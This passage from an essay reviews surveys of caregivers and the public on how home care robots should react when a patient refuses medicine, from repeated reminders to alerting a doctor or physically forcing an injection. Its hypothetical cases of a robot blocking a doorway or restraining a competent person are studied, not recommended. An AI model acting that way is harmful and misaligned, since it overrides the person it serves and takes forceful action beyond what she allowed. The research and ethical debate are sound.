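Acceptance was no different whether Lena stressed benefits or harms. However, the participants were judging a message to somebody else, and a patient with the pen in front of her might react differently. Soares and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and social networks and removed 317 of the original 841 people for missing answers or a failed attention check. About 44 percent of the final sample had cared for someone at home, but only 11.5 percent had needed care themselves.

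### How severity changes the answer

An earlier survey of 223 people in the United States, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, varied both the illness and the robot's response. Respondents considered the case of Annie, who refuses a medicine at home and will develop one of eight conditions without it, ranging in severity from slight vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, they selected which of twelve actions the robot was permitted to take. Some actions affected her privacy, such as texting her doctor, and others affected her autonomy, such as switching off the television or blocking the doorway until she took the medicine.

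Respondents widely accepted that the robot could repeat its request, whatever Annie's condition, and widely rejected restraining her to give her the medicine, even for acute schizophrenia. Their views on other actions depended on how severe the condition was. For the three most severe conditions, they tended to accept that the robot could record her decision or inform her doctor or a person she trusted. They tended to reject most restrictions on her autonomy for the four mildest conditions, but disagreed about those restrictions when the illness was severe.

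This pattern supports asking again after the vitamin refusal and telling someone about the insulin refusal. Respondents also generally found doing nothing less acceptable than the mildest intervention. But none of the eight conditions was fatal, so the survey cannot show whether respondents would have allowed restraint to prevent a death from ketoacidosis.

Respondents may have accepted more interference in the most severe cases because they doubted Annie's capacity, rather than because they thought the harm was greater. The two most severe conditions were both mental illnesses, acute schizophrenia and severe depression. A better survey would describe the same physical illness twice, once with a competent patient and once with a confused one.

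The researchers wanted to turn agreement among respondents into rules for robots. At least three quarters of respondents agreed on about half of the combinations of action and illness, but there was no clear answer for the other half. Even the popular actions make poor rules if applied literally. Participants who discussed Marie's reminders, for example, expected a robot that kept repeating itself to become irritating, although "always repeat the request" sounds harmless to someone reading about one refusal.

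### Caregivers in three countries

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot: those that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Each caregiver rated all four in random order and answered open-ended questions about ethics.

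The caregivers were generally positive about the robots, especially for logistics and physically demanding work, and less so for tasks that need intensive personal contact. They hoped for lighter workloads, less risk and more autonomy for patients. They worried about whether the robots would be dependable, whether humans would supervise them and whether people would lose their jobs. Caregivers in the three countries shared many of the concerns but interpreted and ranked them differently.

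Someone who accepts a type of robot may not accept what it does after a refusal. A nurse, for example, may welcome a robot that measures glucose all night but object if it injects a patient who says no. Still, the results suggest that a maker should ask about each function separately. Caregivers may want a robot to bring the insulin pen but prefer to be the ones who ask why the user doesn't want it.

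The study also shows why results from one country may not hold in another. Londoño and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in the United States and China differed over how autonomous and proactive a robot should be. In another study they cite, people's individual cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of how they included robots socially. A maker that set different defaults for China and the United States could still misjudge many users. The ACCOMPANY researchers, by contrast, found no major differences between French, Dutch and British participants, whose countries are more alike.

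### Comparing the findings

Findings are most consistent for the mildest and most forceful actions. People readily accept reminders about medicine, and they object to a robot physically forcing it on someone. Findings vary more for actions in between, including how long a robot may keep insisting and whether it may take away entertainment.

The focus groups wanted an alarm for Louis despite his objection, whereas participants in the Finnish experiments mostly preferred the nurse to leave the patient unmedicated. People can consistently want a robot to report a serious danger but not to intervene physically with the person in danger. Louis's robot only calls someone, while Lena controls a patient's treatment directly. Louis is also in danger when he cannot get up, whereas Lena's patient can do without the medicine.

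None of these studies tested the hardest version of the insulin case, in which a competent patient refuses a medicine that she will die without. The results on force come from cases where the patient could do without the medicine, and those on severity come from cases where the illness would not kill her. A designer who claimed public support for either accepting or overriding that refusal would be going beyond the data.

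### Limits of invented cases

In their short story, Soares and colleagues state that Mrs M. has no cognitive problems, so participants can judge her refusal without wondering whether she understands it. A home robot would have to find this out. Participants approved of Lena respecting the refusal, but they may not approve of a robot that does so because it failed to notice a stroke.

Readers also judge only once, without having to hear the eighth reminder, wait on the floor for help, feel the needle or clean up afterwards. Someone who approves of an alarm in a focus group may switch it off after the third unnecessary visit. A trial in real homes could measure how opinions of reminders and alarms change with experience, but ethics committees are unlikely to approve one in which a robot forces injections on people who refuse them.

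Averages also hide disagreement. A mean acceptance of 4.54 could come from a thousand people who are all mildly in favor, or from two groups with opposite convictions. A single default might do in the first case, but in the second the robot should ask its user before it insists on anything.

### Why a majority does not settle it

Even a perfect survey would only measure what people think is right. If nine out of ten people approved of forcing insulin on a competent woman, she might be the one who disagreed, and the right to refuse treatment exists partly to protect her from the majority.

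A large majority against force could also be mistaken. Most respondents rejected restraint even for severe illness, but English law sometimes allows a carer to restrain a person who lacks capacity. The respondents may have had a good reason to deny robots that power, or they may not have thought of such a case. Researchers can't tell which by counting answers, but they might by asking respondents for their reasons.

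Defenders of surveys can reply that somebody has to choose the robot's behavior, and that the public has a better claim to choose it than a few engineers. This is persuasive for defaults that a user can change. If most people want the robot to wait ten minutes before reporting a fall, ten minutes is a sensible default, and Louis can ask for twenty. The argument is much weaker for an injection, because the user would be trying to change the setting while the robot was holding her arm.
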